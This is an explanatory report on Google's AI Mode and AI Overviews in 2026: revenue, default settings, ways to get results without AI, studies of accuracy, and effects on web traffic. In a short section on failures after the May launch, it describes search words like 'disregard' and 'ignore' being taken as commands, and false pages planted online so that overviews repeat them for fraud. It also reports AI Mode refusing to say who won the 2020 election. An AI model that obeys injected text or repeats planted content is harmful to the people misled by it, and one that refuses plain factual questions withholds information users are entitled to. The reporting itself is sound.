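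The figures match partly because Alphabet calculates the average cost per click by dividing revenue from clicks by the number of clicks. They still show that growth slowed in clicks, not prices. Clicks rose 11% over the first nine months of the year but 8% in the third quarter, so they must have grown by about 12% or 13% in the first half. The cost per click rose 4% over the nine months, at much the same rate throughout.

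Currency fits that pattern less well than Schindler's other explanations. A weaker yen or euro reduces the dollars Google receives per click but doesn't directly reduce the number of clicks. Fewer ads from Asian retailers would reduce clicks, and so would a shift of searches into AI Mode, where users see fewer ads or have less reason to click on them. Currency could still have had a large effect if advertisers raised their bids at the same time and the higher bids hid it.

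The filing doesn't give enough detail to separate these causes. Its count of paid clicks covers Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play as well as Search, and Google gives no separate figure for AI Mode. Google also hasn't given a figure for the rapid growth in searches. If searches grew by more than 8%, the average search led to fewer paid clicks than a year before.

### How searches can grow faster than revenue

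TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10% as Google's AI search struggles* (2026) notes that Google hasn't disclosed how much less AI Mode earns than ordinary search. Suppose 100 ordinary searches bring in $100. A year later, people make 20 more searches, all in AI Mode, and each of those earns half as much. The number of searches would grow by 20%, to 120, but revenue would grow by only 10%, to $110.

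In this example, AI Mode lowers Google's average revenue per search but raises its total revenue, because every new search adds 50 cents. Schindler described this situation when he told investors that "the majority of AI Mode queries are incremental".

AI Mode reduces revenue only when it replaces searches that would have earned more. Suppose it handles 30 searches, of which 20 are new and 10 replace ordinary searches. Google still has 120 searches in total, but it earns $90 from the ordinary ones and $15 from AI Mode, so its revenue grows by 5% instead of 10%.

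In both cases AI Mode leaves Google with more money than it had the year before. If most AI Mode searches really are new, AI Mode can reduce total revenue only by earning less than half as much per search as the searches it replaces. That could happen if the searches people moved to AI Mode were mainly the most lucrative ones, such as those about insurance or hotels. Schindler didn't specify in his statement which searches make up the minority that aren't new.

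Revenue per search can also understate what a conversation earns, because a conversation can split one need into several searches. If someone asks three questions instead of one before clicking the same ad, revenue per search falls by two-thirds, although Google earns the same amount. Revenue per purchase or per user would be a better comparison, but Google has published neither for AI Mode.

### Will AI Mode catch up?

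Google's success with AI Overviews shows little about whether it can make money from AI Mode. Schindler said in October 2025 that AI Overviews earned at about the same rate as ordinary results. This doesn't conflict with what he said a year later, because the two statements were about different products. An AI Overview sits on a results page that still has its usual places for ads, and people who ignore the summary can click on those ads. AI Mode replaces that page with a conversation, so Google has to earn its money inside the conversation.

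The best reason to expect AI Mode to earn more per search is that Google is bringing ads to more countries. Throughout the third quarter, Google showed ads in AI Mode only in the United States, though people could use it in more than 200 countries and territories. Suppose half of AI Mode's searches came from countries without ads. AI Mode would then earn half as much per search as ordinary Search, even if its American ads did equally well. The ten new countries should close some of that gap, but advertisers pay relatively little in several of them, and Google has named no EU country for the next stage.

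The formats are also new. Google was still testing two of them in May and didn't announce ads on follow-up questions until October. Advertisers are only beginning to learn which offers work in a conversation.

Schindler also said many AI Mode queries were "upper funnel", a marketing term for the stage when people are exploring and haven't decided what to buy. Google could introduce these people to a brand that ordinary search ads would have reached them with too late. But advertisers usually pay less to reach someone who may buy a sofa next year than someone who wants one this week. If AI Mode mainly attracts people who are still exploring, some of the gap comes from what they use it for, and better ad formats won't remove that part.

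Forrester thinks the gap is structural. He argues that currency movements reverse and the World Cup is over, but AI Mode grows every quarter and will keep earning less until the ads in its answers improve. He is right that AI Mode is the only cause on Schindler's list that Google is deliberately expanding. But Google is also trying to improve those ads, so the gap may not be permanent.

There is probably a limit to how many ads Google can put in AI answers. On a results page, users can scroll past the ads above the organic links. An AI answer with as many sponsored recommendations would stop looking like advice, and people might take their questions to another chatbot. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told The New York Times that Google was turning "the best business in the world for 10 years" into one without the same advantages.

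Some of the gap exists because AI Mode doesn't yet carry ads in some countries, and that part should shrink as Google adds them. The rest depends on whether Google can fit enough useful ads into a conversation. This should become clear first in the United States, where AI Mode has carried ads longest. Alphabet's results for the last quarter of 2026 will be the first to include AI Mode ads abroad, but they will also include the Christmas shopping season. Unless Google reports AI Mode's revenue separately, investors will have difficulty telling whether any increase came from better ads or from seasonal shopping.

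## Is AI Mode becoming the default, and can users avoid it?

AI Mode was not the default in early December 2026. Someone who typed a question and pressed Enter still got a page of results, often with an AI Overview at the top. Google has no setting that turns its AI features off, but users can get plain links by using the Web filter or another search engine.

### Offered, prominent or default

AI Mode would be the default only if an ordinary search opened it without the user choosing it. Google's help page lists two buttons and a web address for opening AI Mode, and the user has to choose to use any of them. Google makes AI Mode more prominent when it adds such buttons, moves them to better positions or removes the buttons beside them, but these changes alone don't make it the default.

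A new button matters mainly to people who notice it and are curious, whereas a new default would affect everyone who searches out of habit, including someone who types an airline's name just to reach its website. News stories often treat a new button as a change of default.

### The Chrome test of June 2026

A hidden setting in Chrome is the closest Google is known to have come to changing the default. Windows Report's *Chrome tests redirecting searches to AI Mode instead of Google Search results* (2026) revealed the setting in early June. Named "Fulfill Searchbox Queries in AI Mode", it was in Chrome Canary, Google's test version for unfinished code. It covered both the address bar and the search box on the New Tab page.

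Google was testing a Chrome setting that opens AI Mode instead of the usual results page when a user searches from the address bar. Gangwar (2026) turned it on and got this result by typing "Android Authority" (*Google could make AI Mode the default way to search in Chrome*). Schoon reports that the same happened with anything that wasn't a web address (*Google Chrome tests sending users straight to AI Mode instead of Search*). Schoon found the setting only in the desktop version of Canary, where it was off by default and users had to enable it on a hidden page.

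The engineer who added the setting wrote in the code that it was "just for exploration" and that Google had no current plans to launch it. On June 5, after the story had spread, Google's Rajan Patel wrote on X that it "was an error" and that Google was "not planning to make AI Mode the default for Chrome searches".

Patel didn't explain the error. Android Authority's *Google denies plans to make AI Mode Chrome's default for search* took him to mean that Google had never intended to release the setting publicly. Gadget Hacks found his wording unclear, since even Canary users had to turn the setting on themselves. There are no reports that the setting reached the standard version of Chrome, so ordinary users' searches were probably never redirected.

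Windows Report doubted the engineer's denial in the code. It noted that the setting already handled details such as opening a search in a new tab with Ctrl+click, and that Google had also described AI Overviews and AI Mode as experiments before launching them. The comparison is weak because Google announced those two as public trials and invited people to join, whereas the engineer announced nothing in the note and ruled out a launch for the time being.

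Patel's statement is better evidence of Google's intentions, but it covers only Chrome and Google's plans as of June. Google also has a financial reason to wait, because AI Mode searches still earn less than ordinary ones.

Google has since made AI Mode easier to reach in Chrome. Cubbins (2026) reported in *AI Mode hits Chrome address bars in the UK* that Google brought AI Mode to the address bar in the United Kingdom in August. Sudhanshu K (2026) reported in *Chrome Canary tests AI sidebar on the New Tab page* that in November, Canary had a test sidebar of AI Mode shortcuts on the New Tab page.

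### What Google changed, and what it only tested

The suspicion that Google will change the default predates the Chrome test. On September 5, 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, who manages a Google product for developers, posted on X about AI Mode's new web address. Another user said AI Mode should be the default for Search, and Kilpatrick replied "soon :)", according to TechSpot. Many users were angry. Two days later Kilpatrick said he had not meant that AI Mode was replacing main Search, Rijo reports, and Google's Robby Stein wrote that he "wouldn't read too much into this". Kilpatrick worked outside Search, so his reply was not strong evidence of a plan.

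The table shows the main events since then and whether each one changed where an ordinary search leads.

| Date | What happened | Status | Did pressing Enter lead to AI Mode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 5, 2025 | Kilpatrick replied "soon" about AI Mode as the default | Remark, which he corrected two days later | No |
| June 5, 2026 | Reporters found the hidden setting in Chrome Canary | Test, which Google called an error | Only if the user switched the setting on |
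| August 10 | AI shortcuts replaced the Search button for some users | Test, which Google confirmed | No |
| August 27 | AI Overviews opened at full length for some desktop searches | Test, though several people could reproduce it | No |
| September 15 | An AI Mode button appeared in the search bar on results pages | Test | No |
| October 30 | One user's AI Mode button vanished | Single sighting | No |
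| November 19 | Google added a sidebar of recent AI searches to the desktop home page | Launch | No |
| November 20 | Reporters said the Search button was disappearing worldwide | Reported launch, which Google had not confirmed | No |
| Late November | The home page's AI Mode button became a switch between Search and AI Mode | Launch | Presumably, once the user had switched |

In August, some people saw "Create images", "Ask about files" and "Brainstorm" where the Google Search button had been. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Home Page Create Images, Ask About Files & Brainstorm Buttons* (2026), Stein called this "a small test on desktop" and said that most people press Enter anyway. The Next Web's *Google is testing a homepage without a Search button* reported that the old layout returned when people logged in. Android Authority's *Google is testing Search without the 'Google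 Search' button* (2026) noted that the new page no longer mentioned searching the web. People who prefer the mouse could still run an ordinary search, but only if they knew to click one of the suggestions below the box.

The shortcuts came back in November. Mehta (2026), in *Google’s homepage is losing its iconic ‘Google Search’ button*, described a worldwide rollout that was phasing out the Search button. Dent (2026), in *Google's latest home page redesign makes Gemini even more prominent*, reported that Google was going ahead despite complaints from users and employees. But the Stein announcement Mehta quotes covers only the sidebar, and on November 23 The Yeshiva World's *SEARCH SHAKEUP* still called the missing button a test. Google has therefore confirmed the sidebar's launch, but the button may not have disappeared for everyone.

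Later that month, Google changed the AI Mode button on its home page. *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that each click now switches the page between Search and AI Mode. An accidental click could presumably send the user's next question to AI Mode.

The switch to longer AI Overviews in late August did more to change what people see after an ordinary search. For *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, Kerns (2026) searched Google's desktop site for definitions of various words and got a fully expanded overview every time. Many filled the browser window, so Kerns had to scroll to reach the first link. The same searches on a phone still produced shortened overviews.

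A Google spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that overviews may expand where Google's systems "determine it's most useful for people". The spokesperson cited research in which users found Search more helpful this way, but gave no figures. Overviews stop expanding if the user has already started to scroll.

When someone looks up a word, the first screen may contain only AI text and a box that leads to AI Mode. In this way, Google could make AI answers the normal experience for many searches without changing which page opens when users press Enter.

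In September, the writer Dwayne Cubbins complained that an AI Mode button had replaced the normal search button on his results page, so he had to press Enter for a regular search. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Bar Testing AI Mode Button Inside Search Results Page*, saw the new button too but could search normally. In another Google test, a blue "Send" button replaced the AI Mode button as soon as the user began typing, according to Search Engine Land's *Google tests blue Send button that replaces AI Mode*.

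In October, Len Raleigh reported that the AI Mode button was missing from a private Chrome window but still appeared on other machines. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Removing AI Mode From Search Bar*, couldn't reproduce it. TecStudio's *Google pode testar busca sem a aba dedicada ao AI Mode* (2026) relayed a similar report on November 10, in which the AI Mode tab was missing during private browsing but AI summaries still appeared. Days later, the search consultant Glenn Gabe found both the tab and the "Ask anything" box missing.

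Raleigh's post came a day after Alphabet's shares fell sharply, and some people suspected that Google was checking whether it would earn more without AI Mode. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again*, mentions that theory but thinks this may have been one of Google's routine tests of hiding features from some users. Both could be true, since Google would also hide AI Mode from some users to measure its effect on searches and revenue. Google seems unlikely to be retreating from AI Mode, since it launched the sidebar and the home page switch within the next four weeks.

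### How to get results without AI

Google offers users no setting to turn off AI Overviews or AI Mode, according to PPC Land (2026). Google's support pages describe overviews as "a core Google Search feature" that people can't turn off, in a passage that *How To Turn Off AI In Google Search* quotes. (Google has given website owners some control over how its AI features use their pages, but that doesn't help someone who is searching.)

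**The Web filter** is the most dependable method. After a search, the user clicks "Web" below the search box, or "More" and then "Web", and Google shows a page of links with no overview. According to bushe.co (2026), the filter also removes knowledge panels and most other extras, which makes it less convenient for finding a quick fact. The user must also select it again for each new search from the home page.

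**The address code** &udm=14 applies the same filter when added to the end of a results page's web address. To avoid typing it each time, desktop Chrome users can create a custom search engine with the code built in and make it their default. Every search from the address bar then goes straight to the Web view. PPC Land reports that the code has worked on phones and computers since May 2024, but that Safari users on phones can't build it into their browser's search settings. Google doesn't document the code as a way to remove AI, so it could stop working without notice.

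Chrome may also have a shortcut that needs no setup, which would be useful on a borrowed computer. Make Tech Easier tells users to click the address bar, press W and then the space bar, and choose "Google (web only)".

**Browser extensions** such as Hide AI Overviews can do this automatically, as can websites that add the code to a search and pass it on to Google. Both require users to trust another developer with their searches. An extension that hides part of the page may also fail when Google changes its layout.

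Some older advice for avoiding AI results no longer works well. Adding "-ai" to a search now removes the AI overview only some of the time, according to Search Engine World's *Turn off Google AI Mode Off?*, and swearing in the search, which used to prevent AI results, has stopped working. Make Tech Easier still suggests a switch in Labs but warns that it doesn't work for everyone. PPC Land says Google removed the switch when AI Overviews launched in 2024.

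None of these methods disables AI Mode. Users can avoid it by pressing Enter instead of clicking the AI Mode button, and by ignoring the "Ask anything" box. This is easy enough for people who know the difference, but the box looks like an ordinary place to type another search.

### Other search engines

People who don't want to keep working around Google's design can use another search engine. PPC Land compared ten of them in June 2026. Startpage is the closest substitute for Google, because it can pass searches to Google anonymously and return the results without AI Overviews. DuckDuckGo has its own AI answers but lets users turn them off in the settings. Kagi, which costs $10 a month for unlimited searches, makes its AI features optional. Perplexity wouldn't help, because it answers every query with AI.

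Microsoft released a browser extension on June 5 that turns off AI summaries in its search engine, Bing. The extension also makes Bing the browser's default, and users can't accept one change without the other. Microsoft also supports adding "-ai" to a single Bing search to turn off the summaries without the extension.

### Did people leave Google?

DuckDuckGo reported a rise in interest right after the overhaul. In the six days after Google's conference, its US app installs averaged 18% higher than a week earlier, peaking at 30.5% on May 25. On iPhones and iPads, the average increase was 33%. Visits to its AI-free search page rose 23%. Apptopia, an independent app-tracking firm, also found a 29% increase in DuckDuckGo's average daily US downloads.

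Gabriel Weinberg, chief executive of the rival search engine DuckDuckGo, said Google was "force-feeding AI with no way to opt out". There is no opt-out setting, but Weinberg didn't mention the Web filter, and his company stands to gain if users leave Google.

The figures show that some people looked for an alternative, but PPC Land gives only percentages, not the number of installs, so we can't tell how many. If DuckDuckGo normally had 100,000 US installs a day (an invented figure), an 18% rise for six days would add 108,000 people, a tiny fraction of Google's users. Some people who installed the app may also have tried it briefly and gone back to Google.

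Nobody seems to have published figures on switching after that first week. PPC Land reports that visits to Kagi also rose, but doesn't say by how much. Google's searches grew in the third quarter at their fastest rate in five years, which makes it unlikely that large numbers of users left, although follow-up questions in AI Mode may have inflated that growth. A better measure would be how many of the people who installed DuckDuckGo in May were still searching with it in November.

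## How often are the AI answers wrong?

In February 2026, AI Overviews gave wrong answers to about 9% of difficult factual questions with a known answer. That is the clearest error rate available, but it covers only one kind of question. Most other tests measure something else, such as whether the linked pages support the answer. Much of the evidence also predates the May overhaul. Researchers have since tested overviews on propaganda, health and elections, but there doesn't seem to be a published error rate for AI Mode alone.

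### Three ways an answer can fail

An AI answer can contain a false statement, contain a true one that its linked page doesn't support, or rely on a weak source. The table uses four invented answers about the height of the Eiffel Tower, which is 330 meters, to show how these failures can occur separately.

| Answer | Linked page | True? | Supported by the link? | Good source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
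| 330 meters | The tower's official site, which gives 330 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 330 meters | A hotel's page that doesn't mention the height | Yes | No | No |
| 300 meters | A travel blog that gives 300 | No | Yes | No |
| 300 meters | The tower's official site, which gives 330 | No | No | Yes |

A study that only compares answers with their links would fail the second answer, which is right, and pass the third, which is wrong.

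Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) describes how an AI answer can take accurate facts about different people or companies and attribute them all to one. The answer is then false, even if each fact has a good source.

### What the largest study measured

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 searches between March 13 and April 21, 2026, shortly before the overhaul. They took popular searches in 19 categories from Google Trends and ran them from Virginia, each in a fresh browser so that earlier searches couldn't affect the results.

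An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches. More than half of the sample was about sports, where overviews were fairly rare, so the average is a poor guide to other subjects. Wording mattered even more than subject, as Google showed an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions but 9.5% of the rest. The rate was 84.3% for questions beginning with "how" and 47.9% for those beginning with "who". Because the new search box encourages long questions, overviews may now appear more often.

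Xu and colleagues rated the sources using a published score that combines several sets of credibility ratings for news sites. It runs from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.00, The New York Times at 0.86 and Facebook at 0.41. Pages cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of results. However, the first three links, which most people look at first, scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources. About 40% of the overviews' links had no score.

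Other studies were less favorable. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) found that overviews cited less credible sources than ordinary search did. It used ratings that sort sites into broad classes. For political searches, *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classed 11.4% of overview sources and 10.6% of ordinary results as questionable. That gap is small, and only about half of the sources had a rating.

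Xu and colleagues then used an AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of the linked pages. The pages supported 89.0% of the claims, at least in broad terms. No linked page mentioned another 7.0%. For example, one overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a site that none of its sources mentioned. Linked pages contradicted 2.7% of the claims, including a statement that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. For the remaining 1.4%, the linked pages conflicted with one another.

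The 11.0% of claims without support is not an error rate, because an unsupported claim can still be true. AXS, for example, may well have sold the tickets. The 2.7% of claims that a source contradicted is closer to an error rate, though the source may sometimes be wrong.

| Subject | Searches with an overview | Average source score | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and leisure | 46.1% | 0.74 | 91.4% |
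| Science | 39.9% | 0.77 | 91.8% |
| Health | 26.6% | 0.74 | 94.8% |
| Business and finance | 26.2% | 0.75 | 91.4% |
| Jobs and education | 17.1% | 0.69 | 76.9% |
| Politics | 7.5% | 0.74 | 93.7% |
| Climate | 7.4% | 0.72 | 48.2% |

The low figure for climate comes mostly from a flaw in the measurement. Many of those searches were about the weather, and the forecasts had changed by the time the researchers saved the linked pages. They also couldn't read posts on social media and video sites. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

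When the same search produced an overview on two different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, so other people may not be able to reproduce a wrong answer that someone reports.

### Questions with a known answer

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI company, to test overviews on SimpleQA, a set of more than 4,000 difficult factual questions written by OpenAI. Overviews were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, according to Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*.

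Oumi also checked whether the links supported the answers. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that of 1,609 overviews written with Gemini 3, 39% were correct and had support for every claim. Another 52% gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim, which could be a minor detail added to a correct date.

About a third of the claims in Oumi's test lacked support, three times the share that Xu and colleagues found. Oumi's questions were harder, and it checked claims against only the passages that the links highlighted, while Xu and colleagues used whole pages. A fact two paragraphs below the highlighted passage would count as unsupported in Oumi's test but supported in theirs.

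The Decoder reported that readers couldn't verify 37% of Gemini 2's correct answers from the links, compared with 56% of Gemini 3's. In Webb's account, those are percentages of all the overviews, correct or not, in a comparison of 158 questions. Gemini 3 got more answers right but fully supported fewer of them.

### Health

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google four months after the overhaul and got an overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians list what a good answer should include and avoid. Many were much longer than ordinary searches, which helps explain why overviews appeared so often.

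The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Of the lost accuracy points, 89% were for missing content rather than false statements. In a general check for factual errors, 93.4% of the overviews passed.

For some questions, physicians had also named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the 2,065 overviews on those questions made at least one of them. This rate applies only where physicians had anticipated a particular mistake, so it doesn't show that a fifth of all health overviews are dangerous. In emergencies, 94.9% of overviews told the user to seek care with appropriate urgency.

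A linked page supported only an estimated 56.7% of the statements with links, with a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. For example, one overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the linked pages gave. This result for health looks much worse than the 94.8% in the spring study, but the spring figure came from only 74 overviews, mostly for shorter searches, and a different AI judge.

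Overviews with better support were no more accurate. Even those without links scored about as well as the others. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on what it learned in training, or that Google may write an answer first and then find links to match it. The second explanation fits Google's description of how it adds links.

Overviews also lacked sources more often for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%), though this pattern was weaker among shorter questions. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, an earlier study by Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), covered 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy. According to Agnoli and colleagues, it found that the vast majority of overviews lacked basic medical safeguards.

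### News and elections

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. In mid-July, Google showed an overview for 27 of the questions. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, Google pointed out the false premise in its overview.

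Google's overviews debunked the false stories most of the time. But together, the AI summaries from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo left the stories unchallenged more often than ordinary search results did. The test was easier for ordinary results, because a page of links passed if even one relevant link didn't repeat the falsehood.

Before the November midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services, including AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. Across all questions, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

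The summary gives no separate error rate for either Google feature, but it attributes three-quarters of the clear errors to Claude and Copilot. If each service gave the same number of answers, the other five would have had an average clear-error rate of about 1.8%. Either Google feature could be above or below that average.

The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers on questions from voters in two rounds. It found that the answers had improved but were still incomplete and inconsistent. Between the rounds, in February 2026, Google started showing only links for election searches in private browsing, CyberScoop reported. Some of the improvement may have come from Google writing fewer answers. Across both services, the answers directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

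Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a higher figure, with errors in nearly 36% of election answers. It covers four chatbots, including the Gemini app, but does not directly address Search.

Common Sense Media tested AI Overviews and AI Mode in more than 2,600 interactions and found incorrect and inconsistent answers, according to PBS's *Google's AI search features pose unacceptable risk to children*. The group was mainly concerned with danger to children, so its results can't replace an accuracy test of AI Mode.

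| Test | Date | Sample | Judge | Model behind the overviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, described by Webb | October 2025 and February 2026 | 4,326 factual searches | GPT-5 for accuracy, Oumi's HallOumi++ for support | Gemini 2, then Gemini 3 |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | 55,393 trending searches | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | Probably Gemini 3 |
| NPR and NewsGuard | July 2026 | 30 questions about propaganda | NPR reporters, using NewsGuard's fact checks | Gemini, version not given |
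| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | 3,611 health questions | GPT-4.1 for accuracy, Oumi's HallOumi for support | Gemini, version not given |

All of these tests predate November's switch to Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

### How many wrong answers is that?

Even a small error rate can produce millions of wrong answers. With an assumed one billion AI answers a day and an assumed error rate of 5%, Google would show people 50 million wrong answers a day.

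Chandler reports a much larger estimate of 225 billion false or misleading summaries a year, based on more than 5 trillion searches and Oumi's 9% error rate. But 9% of 5 trillion is 450 billion, so the estimate appears to assume that half of all searches produce an overview. If only 13.7% did, as in the spring study, the total would be about 62 billion a year, or 169 million a day.

Even that figure holds only if ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions. A wrong date in a celebrity's biography also counts the same in it as a wrong dose of medicine.

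### How Google defends its answers

Google said Oumi's study had "serious holes", The Decoder reported. According to Webb, a Google spokesperson argued that SimpleQA doesn't resemble what people search for and has errors in its answer key. Google prefers its own corrected version, which has about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other. That answers the complaint about the key reasonably well, but not the complaint that SimpleQA's difficult, unusual questions are unlike real searches. Google could settle that by publishing error rates for a random sample of real searches.

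Google made a similar complaint about the propaganda test, calling the questions "rare". It also told NPR that many responses counted as failures "provided useful context and links". Links help only users who open them, and rare questions can still matter because a false story does the most harm when few reliable pages have covered it.

In response to the spring study, Google told NPR that overviews sometimes draw on several pages and run related searches. This doesn't explain much, because Xu and colleagues compared each claim with every linked page they could read. If the support was on a page Google hadn't linked, users couldn't check it either.

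Google also says it withholds overviews when it lacks "high confidence in the quality of the responses", and for sensitive, explicit, dangerous or rapidly changing topics. The evidence partly supports this, as overviews were rare for politics but not for health. They appeared for 32.1% of searches on April 2, the day of the Artemis II launch, when much of the news was changing quickly.

Google can write an overview even when Search finds no matching page. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Overviews For No Search Results & Typos*, found overviews saying the user might have made a typo or pressed random keys. These messages are harmless, but they don't summarize top web results.

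### Failures after the May launch

Three days after the overhaul, people who looked up "disregard" got a reply that treated the word as an instruction. "Ignore", "stop" and "remember" caused the same problem, according to MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026). Google said the bug was unrelated to the changes it had announced at I/O. MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026) reports that Google's head of Search later confirmed the system had mistaken the query for a command.

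Google promised a fix and started turning off overviews for such words that same afternoon, according to The Logical Indian. This removed the bad answers, but the model may still have confused searches with commands. In June, *Google's AI Overviews are way too chatty and personal* (Mehta, 2026) described a user who searched for "you mean a lot to me" and got a friendly reply, as if the user had been talking to the AI.

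A more harmful failure involved false information that someone had planted online. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the FBI alleges an Oregon man used AI Overviews to convince women that he was a professional football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of victims. An overview that accurately summarizes a planted page passes a test of whether its sources support it, even though it helps the person who planted the page.

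In late October, AI Mode refused to say who had won the 2020 US presidential election. Katz (2026) found in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will* that the Gemini app correctly named Joe Biden. Molloy (2026) reported in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?* that AI Mode did answer for people in several other countries. Google called the refusal a technical gap. Restrictions on American election questions could explain the difference between countries, but outsiders can't confirm that. A test that counts only false statements would miss this failure.

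### Do users check the links?

Most people don't seem to open the linked sources that could show them an AI answer is wrong. In 2025, before the overhaul, the Pew Research Center found that Americans clicked a link inside an AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Some users may have checked an ordinary result instead, and many had no reason to check a simple fact.

Links may also make people less careful. Agnoli and colleagues cite research showing that people trust AI answers more when they include citations. But in the health test, overviews with links were no more accurate than those without.

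Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that he now prefers to start with AI Mode or a chatbot when he looks for sources on unfamiliar subjects. He recommends asking the AI to recheck its evidence and sources after its first answer, because the second answer is usually better. But the model can misread the same page twice, so users still need to open the sources for anything important.

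## Do AI answers reduce visits to websites?

AI Overviews reduce visits to other websites. In a randomized experiment in early 2026, searches led to 38% fewer clicks on outside sites when Google showed an overview than when a browser extension hid it. The experiment ended three months before the May overhaul, and much of the other evidence is older. AI Mode probably sends even fewer visitors to other sites per search, but the evidence for that is weaker.

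### The experiment that hid AI Overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The researchers also checked each person's browsing history for the previous 20 days to exclude people who rarely used Google or used their computer mainly to fill in surveys.

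Participants installed a Chrome extension and were randomly assigned to one of three groups for two weeks. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

People were assigned to the first two groups at random, so the groups should have been alike except in whether they saw overviews. The overviews are therefore the likely cause of any large difference in their clicks. More than 95% of the people in these groups noticed no change to Google or weren't sure, so they probably weren't adjusting their behavior to suit the researchers.

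Google had an overview available for about 42% of searches. The table separates those searches from the rest. A zero-click search is one where the user doesn't go on to visit an outside website.

| Type of search | Measure | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google had an overview | Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding ads | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google had an overview | Zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
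| Google had an overview | Ad clicks per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Google had no overview | Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding ads | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Google had no overview | Zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

The overviews cut clicks by 38% and raised the number of zero-click searches by 33%. The small differences in the last two rows could be due to chance, as one would expect if the extension changed only the overviews. In June the researchers revised their estimates to 39.8% and 34.5%, according to PPC Land.

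The loss came almost entirely from searches with the overview at the very top of the page, where Google put it more than 80% of the time. On those searches, people averaged 0.32 clicks per search with the overview and 0.60 without it. When the overview was lower down, hiding it made no difference to clicks. Moving overviews down might not bring the clicks back, because Google may put them lower for different kinds of questions.

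The top organic result lost the most clicks. PPC Land reports that the effect was clear for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, but not for searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something. The experiment included fewer of those, so it could have missed a modest effect on them.

The experiment also tested Google's claim that overviews make people search more. People who saw them averaged 98 searches in two weeks, about five more than people who didn't. A difference that small could easily be chance, though the margin of error also allows for a real increase. Even so, people with overviews made fewer total clicks on searches where Google had an overview to show, averaging 16 over the two weeks, compared with 23.5 for people whose overviews were hidden.

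Agarwal and Sen found no sign that overviews made users happier. In a final survey, both groups gave Google about the same scores for overall satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. This counts against Google's claim that overviews are a faster way to get answers, though a five-point scale may not pick up a saving of ten seconds per search. People who didn't know their overviews were missing also had no reason to give Google lower scores for it.

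The sample covers desktop computers but not phones, and people who take paid surveys may search differently from other people. It was also smaller than the roughly 1,500 participants planned in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), which was registered before the study. The shortfall matters little for the main result, because the plan estimated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

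### What a 38% fall means

Suppose 100 people search for how to remove a wine stain, and 50 of them would click through to a website if there were no overview. A 38% fall removes 38% of those 50 clicks, which is 19, and leaves 31. A fall of 38 percentage points would reduce the share who click from 50% to 12%, and leave only 12 clicks. The experiment found a fall of the first kind. (The 0.38 clicks per search in the table is a coincidence.)

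The figure for the rise in zero-click searches is also relative. Their share rose from 54% to 72%, an increase of 18 percentage points, or one third in relative terms.

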